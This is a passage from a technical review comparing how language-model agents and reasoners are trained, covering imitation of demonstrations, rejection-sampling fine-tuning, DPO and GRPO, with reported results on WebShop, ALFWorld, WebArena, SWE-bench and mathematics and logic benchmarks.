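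On unseen ScienceWorld tasks, ETO's advantage over SFT is smaller in success rate than in average reward. ETO succeeded on 78.2% of the tasks, SFT on 73.5% and RFT on 71.1%. The gap between ETO and SFT is about 11 tasks out of 241. A ScienceWorld run can count as a success without earning the full reward, so much of ETO's gain in reward on these tasks probably came from completing more subgoals. On seen ScienceWorld tasks, by contrast, the success rate rose from 70.6% to 80.3%, a larger gain than in average reward. On WebShop it rose from 33% to 37.5%, or nine more tasks out of 200.

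On WebShop, ETO also outscored GPT-4, which had an average reward of 63.2 and was one of the sources of ETO's demonstrations. The SFT agent had already matched GPT-4, presumably because the demonstrations included only GPT-4's better attempts. On some ScienceWorld tasks, the ETO agent reached the full score in fewer steps than the scripted solver.

In ETO, the expert supplied the preferred trajectory except on WebShop tasks where the agent outscored an imperfect demonstration, so the gains did not come from self-generated data alone. RFT adds examples of tasks the agent can already solve, all of which already had demonstrations, whereas ETO trains again on the demonstrations for tasks the agent failed. No baseline gave the agent extra SFT on those demonstrations, so the comparison does not show how much of ETO's gain came from the failures and how much from more training on hard tasks.

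### Learning to shop without demonstrations

For the second comparison, Song and colleagues left out the demonstrations and let the untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat explore WebShop at a temperature of 1.0. They then paired its attempts at the same task by reward. The table compares the results with those of the agents that started from demonstrations.

| Further training | Starting from the untuned model | Starting from SFT on demonstrations |
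|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 63.1 |
| RFT | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| DPO | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| RFT, then DPO | 51.2 | – |

Which method worked better depended on the starting model. On the untuned model, RFT raised average reward by 30.5 points, while DPO lowered it by 5.4. After SFT, RFT added only 0.5 points and DPO added 4.3.

A likely reason is that the untuned model had few good attempts to learn from. It fully succeeded on only 7.5% of the test tasks, so many of its pairs probably compared a poor purchase with a worse one. On such pairs, likelihood displacement can shift probability to even worse attempts. RFT directly raises the probability of the better attempts, which teaches basics such as issuing valid actions and completing a purchase. Once the agent had learned these, DPO had more useful pairs to train on and added another 2.8 points.

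This suggests that an agent should first learn by imitating either an expert or its own successes, and then by contrasting preferred trajectories with rejected ones. Agentic-DPO's score of 0% without initial SFT also supports this order. The comparison between the two columns is imperfect, though, because the preferred trajectories came from the agent itself in the first column and mostly from the expert in the second.

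Even the best training sequence without demonstrations scored 12 points below the SFT agent, which was trained only to imitate demonstrations. It closed about three-quarters of the gap between the untuned model and that agent. ReST-EM's advantage over training on human-written solutions in mathematics did not carry over to this test, although the mathematics comparison covered only problems the model could already solve.

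WebShop was also a favourable environment for self-training. The same untuned model scored 3.8 on seen ScienceWorld tasks and 0 on ALFWorld. If it also failed every ALFWorld training task, RFT would have no successful attempts to train on, and DPO would have no successes to pair with failures.

### Later rounds and single-step pairs

ETO improved the agent for two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld, but further rounds brought no lasting gain and performance eventually declined. On ALFWorld only the first round helped, and after the second and third the agent did worse than after SFT. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Every round uses the same tasks and expert trajectories, so only the failures change. ALFWorld's all-or-nothing reward gives the agent even less new information, because all failed attempts get the same score, however close they came to success.

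They also tried pairs of single actions on WebShop. The agent followed the expert's trajectory up to some step, chose its own next action and finished the task alone. They used the final reward to label this action better or worse than the expert's. With the same training settings as before, the average reward collapsed to 8.3, less than half the untuned model's score. A learning rate ten times lower and a $\beta$ of 0.5 instead of 0.1 prevented the collapse, but the resulting reward of 62.8 was no better than SFT's. A mixture of single-action and whole-trajectory pairs reached 64.3, compared with 67.4 for whole trajectories alone.

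Song and colleagues suspect that the labels were inaccurate. A single final reward is a noisy measure of one action, since an agent can choose well and then fail because of a later mistake. Per-step methods have done better when they estimated an action's value from several continuations or checked that an alternative would have worked. The result is therefore stronger evidence against labelling single steps from one final reward than against training on single-step pairs.

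### Agent Q: separating search from training

*Agent Q* (2024) tests DPO on pairs in which the agent generated both trajectories. The WebShop agent was a version of Mixtral-8x7B already trained on a mix of agent tasks, including WebShop demonstrations. It succeeded on 28.6% of tasks. RFT on its own successes raised this to 31.3%, and DPO on its own successes and failures raised it to 40.6%. The gain from contrasting successes with failures therefore does not require the preferred trajectory to come from an expert, at least once the agent has had some initial training on demonstrations.

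In the same experiments, the original agent's best of eight attempts came close to average human performance and clearly beat a single attempt by the DPO agent. The DPO agent's best of eight was only 0.2 points better than the original agent's. DPO had made good purchases more likely on the first attempt, but had hardly increased the range of tasks the agent could solve. For example, the trained agent still nearly always chose from the first page of results.

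In Song and colleagues' best-of-10 results, by contrast, ten attempts raised the SFT agent's reward on WebShop by only 0.7 points, and a single attempt by the ETO agent scored higher than that. The SFT agent's ten attempts may have been too alike, in which case best-of-10 would understate what it could do. Alternatively, the expert trajectories in ETO's pairs may have taught the agent solutions it would not have found by itself. *Agent Q*'s WebShop pairs contained no such trajectories.

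*Agent Q* next used search to collect better training data. In Monte Carlo tree search, the agent proposes several actions in each state, and the search algorithm repeatedly picks a branch, favouring those that have scored well or had few visits. The agent plays the attempt to the end, and the algorithm credits the final reward to every action along the way. After many attempts, each action $a$ in state $s$ has an average reward $Q(s,a)$. A language model also ranks the proposed actions, which gives a second score $F(s,a)$, and the two are combined as

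$$Q'(s,a) = \alpha\, Q(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\, F(s,a).$$

DPO then trains on pairs of actions from the same state that have different combined scores. The search assigns credit to actions using the agent's own continuations.

On WebShop, tree search added little. The success rate was 42.0% with three proposed actions per state and 42.4% with five, against 40.6% for DPO on ordinary attempts. It was more useful on OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site where tasks take about 14 steps, twice as many as on WebShop. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached the following success rates there.

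| Training on OpenTable | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| SFT | 67% |
| DPO on tree-search pairs, without the model's ranking | 75.2% |
| DPO on tree-search pairs, with the model's ranking | 81.7% |

SFT thus accounts for 48 of the 63 points gained between 18.6% and 81.7%, more than search or preference training. The ranking seems to have helped by catching small slips. The agent sometimes meant to click one time slot but gave the number of another button, and then occasionally recovered. The final reward would not reflect such an error, but the ranking model could flag it immediately. The ranking came from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the same model that the agent started from, so this step needed no stronger teacher. However, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, judged whether each booking had succeeded.

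Repeated training was again unstable. An earlier version of the WebShop agent alternated between sampling and DPO, and its performance varied from run to run. Training on a growing collection of old and new attempts was more stable. The tree-search results come from a single round.

### Self-improvement on WebArena without a verifier

Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks*, tested training without search, demonstrations or a reliable success signal. Their agent, Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat, attempted each of WebArena's 812 tasks once. They discarded attempts in which the agent said it was stuck, declined to answer or caused an error, then fine-tuned the model on steps from the rest.

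The filter kept only 58 attempts, of which about 43%, or 25, had succeeded. Before filtering, 7% of attempts were successes, so the filter improved the data a good deal, but most of the attempts the agent learned to imitate were still failures. The model also invented a set of tasks, with web pages and solutions, as a second source of data.

| Training data | Tasks completed | Types of task solved at least once |
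|---|---|---|
| None | 7.14% | 15.4% |
| Filtered attempts | 8.87% | 19.1% |
| Filtered attempts and invented tasks | 9.36% | 19.1% |
| Invented tasks only | 6.16% | 16.9% |
| Filtered attempts, two rounds | 8.37% | 16.9% |

The best result is a 31% relative improvement, which is only 18 more completed tasks. If the two runs are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.7 percentage points, slightly more than the gain. Some tasks are impossible, so an agent that immediately declares every task impossible completes 4.68% of them. The number of task types completed, which excludes this easy credit, rose from 21 to 26 out of 136.

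The second round produced more training examples, but a larger share of them came from failed attempts, and the agent completed four fewer tasks than it had after the first round. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained on its own unverified attempts can reinforce its mistakes as easily as its skills.

The agent also trained on attempts at the same tasks it was later tested on, although without the correct answers, so the gain may not carry over to new tasks. The experiment did not include an agent trained on demonstrations, so it does not show whether an agent's own data can match an expert's. The result suggests that an agent may improve slightly without a verifier. GPT-4 completed about 14% of the tasks without any such training.

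### RFT after learning from a teacher

Later work on browsing agents followed the more common sequence of training first on a teacher's demonstrations and then on the agent's own successes. For *BrowserAgent*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,300 trajectories in which GPT-4.1 answered questions by browsing Wikipedia. For RFT, the trained agent made four attempts at each question in two training sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The researchers kept only questions with both right and wrong attempts and took the longest correct attempt for each. They then continued training the SFT agent on these attempts, mixed with some of the GPT-4.1 data to preserve the answer format. The scores are percentages of answers that exactly matched the reference.

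| Test | Untuned | SFT on GPT-4.1 trajectories | Then RFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 37.1 | 38.8 |
| HotpotQA | 13.8 | 44.1 | 45.8 |
| PopQA | 24.4 | 43.7 | 43.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 9.7 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| Musique | 3.9 | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| Bamboogle | 8.0 | 45.6 | 50.4 |
| Average | 12.4 | 39.4 | 40.7 |

The teacher's trajectories added 27 points on average, and RFT added 1.3. About half of RFT's gain comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, so its 4.8-point rise amounts to six more correct answers. RFT added 1.7 points on each of the two datasets used for training and made almost no difference on the other three. Grading by a panel of three language models gave a similar result, with the average rising from 46.8 to 48.4.

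Yu and colleagues add that RFT tends to make a poor SFT agent worse. This seems to conflict with the WebShop test, where RFT greatly improved an untuned model. The difference may be due to the verifier. An exact match on a short answer can reward a lucky guess after a confused search, and a weak agent probably makes more such guesses. On WebShop, a high reward requires the right product with the right options, which is harder to get by luck.

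Software agents give the clearest null result. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 2,438 programming tasks from 11 open-source Python projects, each with tests to check solutions. They trained Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B on 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged 19 turns. Its success rate rose from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 3.0% to 15.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 generally easier tasks. The gains were still growing at 491 trajectories, so more demonstrations would probably have helped.

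Pan and colleagues then had the trained 32B agent make six attempts at each task and fine-tuned it on the results, but found this self-improvement ineffective. These agents ran in OpenHands, software that gives the model a command line and a file editor and leaves the planning to it. With MoatlessTools, which takes the model through fixed stages such as finding the relevant code and editing it, self-improvement raised the success rate on SWE-bench Lite to as much as 19.7%. RFT may have worked better there because a fixed workflow leaves the model less to plan, so its successful attempts may contain fewer irrelevant or harmful steps, but the researchers did not isolate the cause.

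The agent's own attempts were more useful for teaching a model to recognise a good repair, which was evidently easier to learn than producing one on the first attempt. Pan and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate whether a trajectory had succeeded, then had the agent make several attempts at each test task and submit the one with the highest estimate. This raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 20.6% to 32.0%, nearly as large a gain as the demonstrations had given.

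In this field, RFT can mean training on another model's successes. Pan and colleagues use the name for training on successes from GPT-4o and Claude. *SWE-smith* (2025) calls its main method rejection-sampling fine-tuning and trains a student model on an expert model's attempts, each up to 75 steps long, that resolve the issue. These results show that filtered demonstrations work well, but they are not evidence that an agent can improve on those demonstrations by itself.

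On web tasks, RFT added little once an agent had learned from good demonstrations. The gains were 0.5 points on WebShop in the ETO comparison, 2.7 in *Agent Q* and 1.3 in *BrowserAgent*. Yu and colleagues tried to counter RFT's bias towards easy tasks by dropping questions the agent always answered correctly, but questions it never answered correctly still contributed nothing.

### Learning from the results of actions

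An agent can also learn from its own actions without sorting them into successes and failures. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang and colleagues returned the agent to states from expert demonstrations, had it try actions the expert had not taken, and recorded what happened next. This required an environment where the agent could try the alternatives, but no reward or verifier.

Implicit world modelling trains the agent to predict the next state $s'$ from the current state $s$ and an action $a$, by minimising

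$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWM}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a,s')} \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a).$$

The agent then trains on the demonstrations as usual. In self-reflection, the model receives the results of the expert's action and several alternatives, then writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. For instance, a $30 red shirt might suit the customer's taste but exceed a $20 budget, while the expert's $15 blue shirt meets both conditions. The agent trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action, alongside the original demonstrations.

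The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. All are success rates except those for SearchQA, a question-answering test scored by the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference. TravelPlanner tests trip planning, and BFCLv3 tests the use of programming tools over several turns.

| Environment | Source of demonstrations | Imitation only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
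| ALFWorld | Optimal trajectories | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | Optimal trajectories | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| WebShop | People | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | People or models | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| TravelPlanner | Synthesised with a language model | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 | Synthesised with a language model | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| τ-bench retail | Synthesised with a language model | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
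| SearchQA | Synthesised with a language model | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |

Both methods also beat imitation in every environment with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Some of the gains are small, but 48 gains in 48 comparisons are very unlikely to be due to chance. World modelling used the same number of training updates as imitation, so longer training does not explain its gains.

On WebShop, an agent trained on its own experience and an eighth of the expert demonstrations (about 200 trajectories) outperformed one trained to imitate all of them. On ALFWorld, half the demonstrations were enough to outperform full imitation. The agent's own actions can therefore replace many of the expert demonstrations, but not all, since these still supply the starting states and the actions to imitate.

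The success of world modelling is surprising because training on observations made almost no difference by itself in the earlier experiment on command-line agents. But those observations followed actions in recorded demonstrations, whereas most of the observations here followed actions other than the demonstrated ones. On WebShop, the agent also learned to predict short summaries instead of raw pages, which would remove much of the noise.

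Zhang and colleagues used the same alternative actions to test DPO, with the expert's action preferred and the alternatives rejected. Training collapsed within tens of updates on both WebShop and ALFWorld. The best checkpoints before the collapse scored 53.1% and 82.8% respectively, better than imitation but worse than either of the new methods. The collapse resembles that of ETO's single-action version, and the squeezing effect may have contributed. On ALFWorld, they had drawn eight alternatives at random from the permitted actions in each state, so many were probably actions the agent would hardly ever choose, and some may have been good ones. Agentic-DPO uses similar pairs, but rejects the agent's most probable wrong action and keeps an SFT term in the loss, which may explain why it fared better.

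Self-reflection seems to have required seeing the results of the actions. In a version based on STaR, the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing the results of any alternative. This lowered the success rate on WebShop from 47.3% to 25.0%, and on ALFWorld from 80.5% to 74.2%. The model could presumably invent plausible but false reasons, and the agent then learned to reason that way.

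Finally, Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO on ALFWorld from each starting point, including the untuned models. These runs again compare demonstrations with an agent's own attempts, this time with a verifier scoring the attempts and the agent generating new ones throughout training.

| Starting point | Llama-3.2-3B, before and after GRPO | Qwen-2.5-7B, before and after GRPO | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after GRPO |
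|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 8.6% → 78.9% | 14.8% → 77.6% | 25.0% → 83.6% |
| Imitation | 78.1% → 92.2% | 78.1% → 91.4% | 80.5% → 93.8% |
| World modelling | 83.6% → 97.7% | 82.8% → 96.9% | 85.9% → 97.7% |
| Self-reflection | 85.9% → 99.2% | 82.0% → 97.7% | 85.2% → 98.5% |

With no demonstrations, GRPO brought the three models to 78.9%, 77.6% and 83.6%. Imitating about 21,000 optimal expert actions brought them to 78.1%, 78.1% and 80.5%. The scores look like fractions of 128 tasks. If so, the largest gap is four tasks, so the two kinds of training were about equally good. PPO's poor results on ALFWorld in the ETO comparison therefore reflect that set-up more than reinforcement learning for agents in general.

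Unlike Llama-2, the untuned models also had successes to learn from, because they already solved between 9% and 25% of the tasks. Even so, training from that starting point was unstable and gave the worst final results in all three environments that Zhang and colleagues tested (ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA). On ALFWorld, imitation followed by GRPO beat either method alone by at least 10 points with every model.

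## Comparisons that hold the tasks and the verifier fixed

GRPO raised every agent in the ALFWorld experiment well above imitation, but the result does not show which part of GRPO was responsible. GRPO differs from RFT in how it uses failures, how fresh its samples are and how much weight it gives each task. Separating these effects requires experiments that give both methods the same tasks and verifier. The experiments below use reasoning and programming problems, so they can isolate a mechanism but do not show how large its effect would be for agents.

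### Failures, freshness and task weights

RFT deletes failures and makes several passes over stored samples, whereas GRPO lowers the probability of failures and keeps drawing new samples.

GRPO and RFT also weight successes differently. In a group of eight attempts with one success, GRPO gives that success a weight of 2.65. If seven of the eight succeed, each success gets 0.38, so the total is still 2.65. RFT would give the easier task seven times as much weight as the harder one. GRPO also drops tasks as the policy masters them, because groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail provide no training signal.

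To measure the effect of failures, researchers can run the same training twice on fresh samples and ignore the failures in one run. To measure freshness, they can train on successes only, once with stored samples and once with new ones. To measure weighting, they can cap or rescale each task's successes. The starting model, number of attempts and tuning effort should also match. PPO scored poorly in the ReST and ETO experiments, but researchers can learn little from a baseline that runs badly. GRPO differs from single-round RFT in its use of failures, sample freshness and weighting, so comparing the two measures only the combined effect.

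### A controlled test on counting problems

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, measured this combined effect on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. In each problem, the model must filter and transform a range of integers, then compute a single number from the result. One problem is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median, which is 652. A program can check every answer exactly.

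A problem counted as easy if the untrained model solved it in at least six of eight attempts, medium if in two to five, and hard if in one or none. Chaudhry then built three training sets. The easy set has 100 easy problems, and the mixed set is about a third easy, a third medium and a third hard. The curated set has the 73 problems from the mixed set that the model solved in some attempts but not others, which are the ones that give GRPO a learning signal.

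For RFT, the untrained model made 192 attempts at each problem and was then trained on all the distinct correct ones. GRPO made 300 updates, each using 64 new attempts. On the easy and mixed sets, both methods used 19,200 attempts in total. Chaudhry tried nine configurations of RFT on each set and kept the best, but took GRPO's settings from earlier work without tuning them, so the tuning favoured RFT.

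The table shows results on 300 new problems. These are averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model and the last two rows. The second column shows the average accuracy over eight sampled attempts, and pass@64 covers only 100 of the problems.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| RFT, easy | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
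| RFT, mixed | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
| RFT, curated | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| RFT, curated, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, reward for format only | 63.7% | 60.3% | 94.0% |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7% | 33.6% | 91.0% |

On the curated set, GRPO beat RFT by 10.9 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 15.1). GRPO had more attempts on that set (19,200 against 14,016), but its lead was similar on the easy and mixed sets (8.4 and 9.2 points), where both methods had the same number of attempts.

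Single-round RFT hardly changed greedy accuracy but raised sampled accuracy by 9 to 12 points. Rewarding the model only for stating an answer in the right format raised sampled accuracy by 18 points, so RFT may have taught the model mainly to finish its answers properly.

Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated sets came from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29% of these, the RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO model trained on the mixed set 58%. Even the GRPO model trained only on easy problems solved 41%.

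RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated set than on the mixed one, although Chaudhry had predicted that curation would give it most of GRPO's advantage, on the theory that GRPO works largely by choosing informative problems. Accuracy could shift by up to 2.3 points when the same model ran on a different machine, so curation may not have hurt, but it did not help. It also left much of RFT's weighting problem in place, because the number of successes kept for each problem still rose with the model's success rate. In the mixed set, hard problems made up 34% of the problems but only 7% of RFT's training examples. A cap on successes per problem might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry did not test one.

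Refreshing the samples over three rounds of RFT, with 64 attempts per problem in each round, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. Part of this gain could come from the slightly longer training, and the gain is also close to the variation between machines. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO's use of failures, much more frequent refreshing, weighting of tasks, larger number of attempts or higher learning rate.

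GRPO's models also wrote longer solutions, and any solution that reached 4,352 tokens counted as wrong. On the main test, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points even if every truncated RFT solution had been right and every truncated GRPO solution wrong, so truncation cannot explain its lead. On a set of longer problems, GRPO led by 3.0 to 8.3 points, but 20% to 55% of its solutions hit the limit, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those results. When Chaudhry later doubled the limit for the curated models, GRPO led by 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the longer problems.

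The experiment used one synthetic task and one base model, trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. RFT also never clearly exceeded the untrained model's greedy accuracy, so the results may reflect this RFT recipe on 100 problems more than learning from successes in general.

### Filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples

Two earlier studies found a much smaller gap when the model trained on its own current successes. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) drew on about 860,000 mathematics problems in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. In each iteration, the current model attempted 1,024 of them four times each. Their method, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), trained the model on only the correct attempts, so it amounts to RFT with fresh samples in each iteration.

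The team used each batch of samples for more than one update, so later updates trained on samples from a slightly older version of the model. RAFT++ corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. It stops raising a token's probability once this ratio passes a limit. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, after the team had tuned every method.

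| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | – |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| REINFORCE, mixed groups only | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ trained only on successes and finished within a point of GRPO on both models. Plain RAFT, which is closer to ordinary RFT, trailed GRPO by 4.0 and 2.5 points. RAFT++'s improvement over plain RAFT depended on limiting the ratio, since adding the ratio without the limit made RAFT worse.

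RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations and then slowed. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, had fallen quickly, leaving it fewer new solutions to learn from. Loosening the limit on increases in probability slowed this fall and improved the later results. Training on failures therefore seems to have helped mainly by preserving variety, which fits what Zhu and colleagues found when they trained on failures alone.

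Training on failures could also do harm. This version of REINFORCE gave each failure a reward of −1, so when all four attempts at a problem failed, the update made those attempts less likely without favouring any particular alternative. Dropping these groups of attempts improved results greatly, while dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, added little. Xiong and colleagues conclude that most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes from ignoring problems on which every attempt failed.

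In the second study, *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO is essentially filtered supervised fine-tuning with the failures included. They replaced GRPO's varying weights with equal, fixed ones and found similar accuracy. Both versions lower the probability of failures, which RFT does not, so this result is little evidence about training on successes alone. They tested that kind of training separately, and always used samples from the current policy. In Countdown problems, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Each cell shows accuracy on GSM8K and then on Countdown.

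| Training | Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9% / 37.7% | 78.2% / 71.4% | 84.6% / 56.0% |
| Successes and failures | 55.7% / 37.9% | 76.4% / 65.9% | 83.5% / 54.9% |
| Successes only | 51.7% / 44.0% | 75.0% / 53.6% | 82.0% / 56.9% |
| Failures only | 55.3% / 0% | 76.0% / 0% | – |

On GSM8K, training on successes alone came within about 4 points of GRPO. On Countdown, it scored 6 points higher than GRPO with the smallest model but 18 points lower with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Countdown scores also depended on other settings. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model raised the smallest model's score from 37.7% to 42.4%.

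Training only on failures worked on GSM8K but failed completely on Countdown. The untrained models almost never solved Countdown problems, so there were hardly any right answers to gain the probability that wrong answers lost.

### What could explain the different gaps

The gap between GRPO and training on successes alone tends to shrink as the samples get fresher. It was 10.9 points when Chaudhry sampled once and 7.7 with three rounds. With continual sampling, it was 4.0 and 2.5 points for RAFT and less than 1 for RAFT++. Freshness therefore plausibly explains much of the disagreement, which is consistent with several ReST-EM rounds working better than one large round.

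Other differences between the studies could produce the same pattern. Chaudhry's RFT models made four or eight passes over solutions to at most 100 problems. With 860,000 problems, a model can train for hundreds of iterations without repeating a problem, so it has much less opportunity to memorise. GRPO did well on Chaudhry's 100 problems, though, so a small problem set may mainly handicap methods that train repeatedly on stored solutions.

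Weighting is another possible cause. Samineni and colleagues dropped every group in which all attempts succeeded, even when they trained on successes only. This avoids much of the surplus of easy examples in Chaudhry's RFT data.

Freshness cannot be the full explanation either, because adding failures raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Countdown from 53.6% to 65.9% even though all versions trained on fresh samples. The most informative missing experiment would repeat Chaudhry's test with a version of RFT that resamples at every update. Stale samples would explain the gap if this version matched GRPO, and any remaining gap would have to come from failures or the weighting of tasks.

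Training on failures may also make attempts longer. GRPO in its original form averages over the tokens of each attempt, so each token of a 1,000-token failure gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token failure. Samineni and colleagues argue that this encourages long failures, and in their experiments wrong answers grew longer when training used failures but not when it used only successes. Chaudhry's version of GRPO did not average this way, yet its solutions also became longer, so there must be other causes. Longer attempts would be a greater drawback for an agent whose tool calls each cost money.

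### Adding DPO to the comparison

In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, iterative DPO scored lowest among the trained Qwen models, 3.5 points behind RAFT. Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) found the reverse on logic puzzles in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on multiple-choice questions from LogiQA-v2. The model writes thoughts, actions and observations in the ReAct format, but it makes up the observations itself because there is no environment.

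They first ran SFT on solutions from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, then sampled ten solutions per question from the resulting model. One of their methods, pDPO, also considers the quality of individual steps. It reruns the model from intermediate steps to estimate how promising they are, trains a reward model on those estimates, and adds pairs of correct solutions in which one has clearly better steps. ReClor is a second set of logic questions, which these models did not train on.

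| Training | LogiQA-v2 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.5% | 53.4% |
| RFT | 47.8% | 52.3% |
| ReST-EM, one round | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| ReST-EM, two rounds | 48.7% | 52.8% |
| DPO | 53.1% | 60.4% |
| pDPO | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| pDPO, then a second round of pDPO | 57.3% | 61.8% |
| pDPO, then PPO | 56.2% | 61.2% |
| pDPO, then GRPO | 57.3% | 61.7% |

DPO beat RFT by 5.3 points on LogiQA-v2 and by 8.1 points on ReClor. On ReClor, RFT and ReST-EM did slightly worse than SFT. When Jiao and colleagues limited RFT to the three correct solutions per question that their reward model rated highest, accuracy rose only slightly, from 47.8% to 48.1%.

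The last two rows, PPO and GRPO, can't be compared fairly with RFT because both methods started from the pDPO model and received rewards for individual steps as well as answers. They were also run only once, while the other results are averages of three runs. GRPO did as well on LogiQA-v2 as a second round of pDPO from the same starting point, but it took over 40 hours on four processors, while the DPO methods took less than 16.

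The rankings of DPO and RFT probably conflict because the studies started from different models and compared DPO with different forms of imitation. Jiao and colleagues started with a model that had already learned the format from a teacher, and compared DPO with one or two rounds of imitation. Xiong and colleagues started with a base model and compared DPO with imitation on constantly refreshed successes. On WebShop, DPO helped after SFT but hurt an untuned model. The ranking of DPO and GRPO is also unsettled, since Lanchantin and colleagues found the two about equal when they refreshed the DPO pairs regularly.

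*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) compares DPO with GRPO on programming. Its ReST-DPO baseline is ReST-EM with DPO in place of SFT. In each of two rounds, this baseline draws 30 solutions per problem, scores each by the share of tests it passes, and trains on pairs of solutions. Qwen3-8B's average score over six benchmarks was 50.3 before training, 52.6 after ReST-DPO and 59.0 after GRPO.

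Nearly the whole difference comes from APPS-500, a sample of 500 programming problems on which ReST-DPO scored 15.3 and GRPO 40.3. Both methods averaged 69.5 over the other five benchmarks. With the three other models in the main comparison, GRPO led overall by only 0.5 to 2.4 points after two rounds.

A difference in rewards may partly explain the APPS-500 result. GRPO's reward included a tiny bonus for a required piece of text and a tiny penalty for superfluous characters, neither of which ReST-DPO used. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so when all eight solutions fail every test, it scales up the small differences from these terms until they count as much as differences in test results would. The terms could therefore have taught the model an output format on problems where ReST-DPO had no pairs. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 11.8 on APPS-500, below older coding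 models that scored 20 to 29, which may be because it often got the format wrong.

Zhoubian and colleagues also combined stored successes with online learning. Their ReST-GRPO drops problems on which the rewards hardly vary, then truncates the best stored solution to each remaining problem at several points. GRPO then samples completions from both the original problems and these partial solutions. The stored text gives the model a better starting point on hard problems, but the model does not train to imitate it. After 2,000 updates, APPS-500 scores were 18.0 for GRPO, 19.3 with the filter alone, 19.0 with partial solutions alone and 20.7 with both. Total compute, including the initial sampling, was about the same as for GRPO. For an agent, ReST-GRPO would need a restartable environment, as EEF does.

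### Solving more problems, or solving them more reliably

Chaudhry's pass@64 results suggest that training made the model more reliable without increasing the range of problems it could solve. GRPO raised the accuracy of a single sampled attempt from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%, but no trained model solved more problems than the untrained one when each had 64 attempts. Zhu and colleagues found similar results on MATH, and *Agent Q*'s best-of-eight scores suggest the same for shopping agents.

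However, the test could hardly have shown that training widens coverage, because the untrained model already solved 98 of the 100 problems within 64 attempts. Some of its successes may also have been lucky guesses, since the answer is a single integer and the verifier does not check the reasoning. A better test would require problems that the untrained model still fails after a very large number of attempts.

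Evidence from models' internal representations is also limited. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined how GRPO changed these representations in models that played tic-tac-toe. Training added no information about the game's concepts, but changed which existing features dominated. This is consistent with training making the models more reliable, though they had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the game is very simple.

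The distinction also depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raised the 5% to 80%, pass@64 would barely change, but a user who gets only one attempt would usually succeed instead of nearly always failing.

On long tasks, better reliability can look like wider coverage, even if the agent has learned no new kind of action. Suppose an agent has to get 20 independent steps right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time and has a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. At 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time and would almost certainly succeed within 64 attempts.

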